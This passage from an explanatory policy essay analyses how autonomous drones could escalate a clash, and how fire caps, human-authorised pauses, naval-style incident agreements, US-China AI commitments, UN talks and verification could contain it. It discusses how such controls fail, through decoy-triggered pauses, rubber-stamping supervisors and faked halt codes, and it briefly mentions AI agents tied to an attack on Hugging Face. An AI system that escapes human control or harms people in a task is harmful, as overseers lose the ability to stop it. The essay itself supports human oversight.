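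A halt is much harder to impose in war than in a financial market, because no authority has power over both sides. A military can switch off only its own weapons, so a common halt would need the rival's consent. Each side in a battle also has its own count of who fired what, whereas traders watch the same index.

### A cap and a pause at work

One side can still build a circuit breaker into its own system. Suppose the South fires 1.05 shots for every shot it receives, and the North fires 1.2. The loop gain is then 1.26 per round trip, and each round trip takes four seconds. Suppose also that the South opens fire by mistake and the North's supervisor needs a minute to understand what is happening.

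The North now adopts two limits. Its whole force may fire at most 15 shots in each automatic reply, and after two replies, it pauses automatic counterattacks for five minutes unless a person authorizes more fire. The table shows how many shots the North fires automatically in the first minute, assuming it has enough ammunition.

| The North's rule | South opens with 10 shots | South opens with 100 shots |
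|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,432 | 14,322 |
| Cap only | 222 | 225 |
| Pause only | 27 | 271 |
| Cap and pause | 27 | 30 |

The cap alone turns a growing exchange into a steady one, which continues at about 15 shots a side every four seconds. The pause alone stops the exchange, but after a large opening attack, the two replies are also large. With both limits, the North never fires more than 30 shots before a person decides what to do.

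The South fires its opening attack plus 1.05 shots for each shot the North fires. If it opens with 10 shots and the North fires 27, the South fires about 38 in all. Both sides stop within about ten seconds, long before the supervisor is ready to intervene. The North doesn't need to know the South's response ratio to set these limits. If the ratio were 3 instead of 1.05, the South would still open with 10 shots and fire at most 100 in all (10 + 3 × 30).

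### When the limits fail

The example assumes that the South only reacts. The South could instead launch a saturation attack, which tries to overwhelm a defence with more weapons than it can handle. Suppose the South attacks with 40 launchers that each fire one missile a minute, and each Northern shot has a 50% chance of destroying a launcher. The North's 30 automatic shots, each at a different launcher, would destroy 15 on average. The other 25 could fire 125 missiles during a five-minute pause.

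If the supervisor can release more fire after one minute, only 25 missiles arrive before that decision. A pause should therefore stop automatic counterattacks but still let people order them, and it should never stop interception. Even so, 25 missiles may be more than the North can bear, especially if some would hit the weapons it needs to fire back. A commander who expects a massed attack has good reason to raise the cap, though this would lead to a larger exchange if the alarm is false.

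The South might also trigger the pause on purpose, using two cheap decoys to provoke the North's two automatic replies and then launching its real attack during the pause. It might even exploit the pause without planning to. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) warns that weapons programmed to seize every tactical opportunity could treat an opponent's lull as a chance to escalate. Leys points out that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one. To make its pause less predictable, the North could vary the length at random or keep the rule secret. But a secret pause cannot reassure the South, because it looks like any other gap in the firing.

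The supervisor could also fail, because automation bias can turn approval into a habit, especially after months of correct alarms. If the supervisor releases each further reply after ten seconds without checking anything, a round trip takes 12 seconds. With no cap, the exchange would grow about threefold a minute, compared with 32-fold if it were fully automatic. With the cap, the North would fire up to 75 shots a minute, compared with about 225 if the exchange were fully automatic. The supervisor would still slow the exchange, but only the cap would limit the size of the replies.

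The North could require a more senior person to approve each successive release, much as the stock market's second and third limits interrupt trading for longer than a single brief pause would. The supervisor on duty might approve the first extra reply, a regional headquarters the second and a minister the third. Each step adds delay but also brings in someone who may have other information and has not spent the night watching the same screen. Commanders could also insert recorded false alarms into exercises to see whether supervisors reject them.

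Checking would have to continue after the weapon enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the US Government Accountability Office questioned officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. If nobody examines a deployed weapon's records, an exchange may begin before its commanders discover that a supervisor approves everything.

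## Agreements between rivals

The North can cap its automatic replies and pause its counterattacks on its own, but the South will see only a gap in the firing. With an agreement, the South could know what the gap means. The two sides could also agree on shared rules for approaching each other and a way to report accidents.

In the earlier example, a drone without a link to its operator returned restraint in only 40% of cases. Suppose the two governments agree that an aircraft holding fire will transmit a certain code, and both program their drones to stop shooting when they receive it. If 90% of transmissions get through, the drone returns restraint in 90% of cases without an operator's help. An enemy could still jam the code or send it without holding fire.

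### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft made threatening movements at close range, and warships sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiations took only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs were discussing practical matters away from political attention.

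FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the rules. The table sets some of them beside invented equivalents for drones.

| Rule for American and Soviet crews | Possible rule for drones |
|---|---|
| Surveillance ships keep a safe distance from the ships they watch | Stay at least 2 kilometres from the other side's crewed ships |
| No simulated attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft | Never point a targeting radar at the other side's craft |
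| Use accepted international signals when manoeuvring nearby | Transmit an agreed code before turning towards the other side's craft |
| As a rule, give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft | Give the same notice of exercises in which software will fire weapons |
| Pass on information about incidents through naval attachés | Report any unintended shot within an hour |

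The original rules leave a lot to judgement. A captain can work out what distance is safe in a particular sea, and a pilot knows roughly what it means to approach with "the greatest caution and prudence". Software needs numerical limits, so negotiators would have to specify much of what the two navies left to their officers.

The agreement also required annual meetings to review how it was working. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to the other side's nonmilitary ships. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". This was one official's impression of an agreement his own navy ran, and it does not show how much of the decline the agreement caused. Better relations do not obviously explain the decline, though, because Lehman had already praised the agreement in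 1983, the year of the Soviet false alarm, when relations were poor.

The agreement did not limit either navy's size or weapons, and it could not prevent a collision that one side wanted. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and the USS Caron, which were passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. Each side understood what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there. They later settled the disagreement in a joint statement on the law.

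In June 1989 the two governments signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which covered their armed forces in general, not just their navies. It let them designate special caution areas in which their forces would take extra care around each other.

The United States and China have weaker arrangements. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* lists a 1998 agreement that set up consultations on maritime safety between their defence ministries. In 2014 they and 19 other countries adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, after China had objected to earlier versions that suggested the code would be legally binding. Having a counterpart to call also does not guarantee a conversation. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his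 Chinese counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum in which governments share information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on American-Chinese talks about maritime incidents. He and Paul Scharre had earlier suggested measures including markings, areas closed to autonomous weapons, rules of behaviour, and notification after accidents.

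A marking could be a light or a radio code showing that software is in control. A pilot who saw it would know that the aircraft ahead might react to a sudden turn within a second, and would not expect it to understand hand signals. But an enemy who saw it would also know that nobody is aboard, and might be more willing to shoot at a marked drone because people respond less strongly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crew. Commanders would probably switch the marking off once a war had begun, so it is mainly useful beforehand.

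Closing an area to autonomous weapons would keep the two sides' machines apart. If both countries had kept their armed drones out of the middle of the strait, the North's drone would have had no Southern drone within range when it misread the flash of sunlight. This measure is the simplest to understand and monitor, but the hardest to negotiate when both countries claim the same water, because either may fear that withdrawing its drones will look like giving up its claim.

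Rules of behaviour apply where the two sides do meet. For example, the North and South could agree that a drone must transmit a warning and wait ten seconds before firing at an aircraft that has not fired. The wait would give the North's software time to detect that the "missile" was not moving. It would not help against a real shot, but drones could still intercept incoming weapons during the wait.

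Notification comes last, after a malfunction. The North would tell the South which drone had fired, that nobody had ordered it to, and what the North had done to stop it. A claim of accident is easy to make, but it becomes more convincing if the North also grounds the other drones that run the same software, because an attacker would want to keep using them. Grounding them would make the North safer if the fault was real, but more exposed if the South was planning an attack.

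### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites this as a sign that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The commitment doesn't cover conventional weapons, which autonomous systems already carry.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The quoted passages differ mainly in that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", and neither passage defines an incident.

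Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest several kinds of incident that could lead the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its companies to report such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A drone that fires by mistake over a strait might not fit either description.

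On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and would include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in different ways:

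- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)).
- No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

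If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone may not return fire by itself. If they need only take part in launching a major operation, a person can send out a hundred drones and let them decide every shot afterwards. A small clash between drones could also grow into a major operation without anyone launching one.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did put in writing the older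 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide whether returning fire counts as a "major military action".

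### The UN talks and the military AI summits

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to A News, a group of government experts had agreed before the treaty's review conference in November 2026 on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

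The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker result, which gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, a month earlier at the General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

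InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention requires the consent of all 128 parties, so a few governments can block an agreement. Some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Those talks could produce a treaty faster, but it would do little for crisis stability if the countries most likely to face each other with autonomous weapons did not join.

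These talks are mainly about protecting civilians and other people in war, so even a successful treaty might not address escalation between machines. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects are unpredictable. The first ban would not cover the drones over the strait, which shoot at aircraft. The second might cover them, but rivals do not test their weapons against each other, so neither side could know beforehand how predictable an encounter would be.

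Countries have agreed to non-binding declarations more quickly. Horowitz notes that 60 countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its principles, and that the United States and China did not.

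### Can anyone check what the software will do?

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a submarine, but a limit on autonomy may consist of a few lines of code, which a government could change the day after an inspection without the inspectors knowing. Governments also have good reason to refuse such inspections, because a rival that examined their targeting software would learn how to deceive it.

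Rivals can check some limits by watching what the drones do. Suppose the South has agreed to keep its drones 2 kilometres from the North's ships, but the drones break the rule in 5% of encounters. After 60 encounters, the North has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of having seen at least one violation. It would need a way to measure distance but no access to the software. It could raise any violations at annual meetings like those of the two navies.

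This method cannot reveal a setting that the South will use only in a war. The drones might obey the rule in a thousand peacetime encounters and then receive new orders overnight. Keeping the machines out of range of each other is better protection, because drones with new software would still have to move visibly before they could attack. If the drones' weapons reach 2 kilometres and the two sides stay 20 kilometres apart, a drone flying at 50 metres a second needs six minutes to come within range. Even if both sides rush forward, a supervisor has three minutes. The same gap would be useless between ships whose missiles fly 100 kilometres.

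After an incident, the two sides could also examine the drone's records. To reveal any later changes, the drone could regularly transmit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its log. If the North released the log, the South could recalculate the code and see whether it matched. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the transmission, but not that the log was accurate.

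### Abuse of a declared limit

Any signal that stops a machine from shooting is useful to an attacker. If the North's systems don't fire on aircraft that transmit the agreed code, the South's aircraft could transmit it while moving into a better position.

The less a side risks by trusting a signal, the more often the signal can be abused before that side should ignore it. In the earlier example, firing to save a drone was worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack was above 98%, but the threshold for saving a ship was 20%. If a third of the aircraft that sent the code were really attacking, the North's drones should still respect it when only they were in danger, but its ships should not. An agreement could therefore let drones rely on the code alone among themselves, but require an aircraft near a crewed ship to both send the code and leave the area.

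A government also doesn't have to publish every limit in its software. The South needs to know how to avoid being shot at and how to end an exchange, but the North can keep secret how many shots its systems may fire before they pause, because the South could use that number to time an attack.

Some abuse would remain, and a rival that wanted a war would accept the consequences of being caught. But if the South planned further dealings with the North, it would have a reason not to fake the code, because the North would stop honouring it and the South's own drones would lose their protection.

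### When a hotline is too slow

Two drones that return fire within seconds would destroy each other or run out of ammunition long before officials could call each other to stop the exchange.

A call between rivals that comes far too late to stop the first exchange can still affect what happens next, because people usually decide whether to send more forces. Suppose each clash leads to another 70% of the time. There will then be 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, clashes on average, including the first. If a prompt explanation lowers the chance of another to 30%, the average falls to about 1.4, so the call may prevent most of the later clashes.

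An agreed code can work faster than a call because software can send and obey it. The North's officer saw the mistake on video and ordered a halt within two seconds, so a code could have reached the South's drone before its next shot. The governments could exchange cryptographic keys to prevent a third party from forging the code. They would have to do so in peacetime and then keep the equipment working, which is another use for regular meetings.

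A fast message also has to be accurate. The first American account of the Vincennes shootdown was wrong, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A government that has to report within an hour may know only that one of its drones has fired. It should report that and explain the cause later, because a wrong explanation could make the rival doubt the next report, even a true one.
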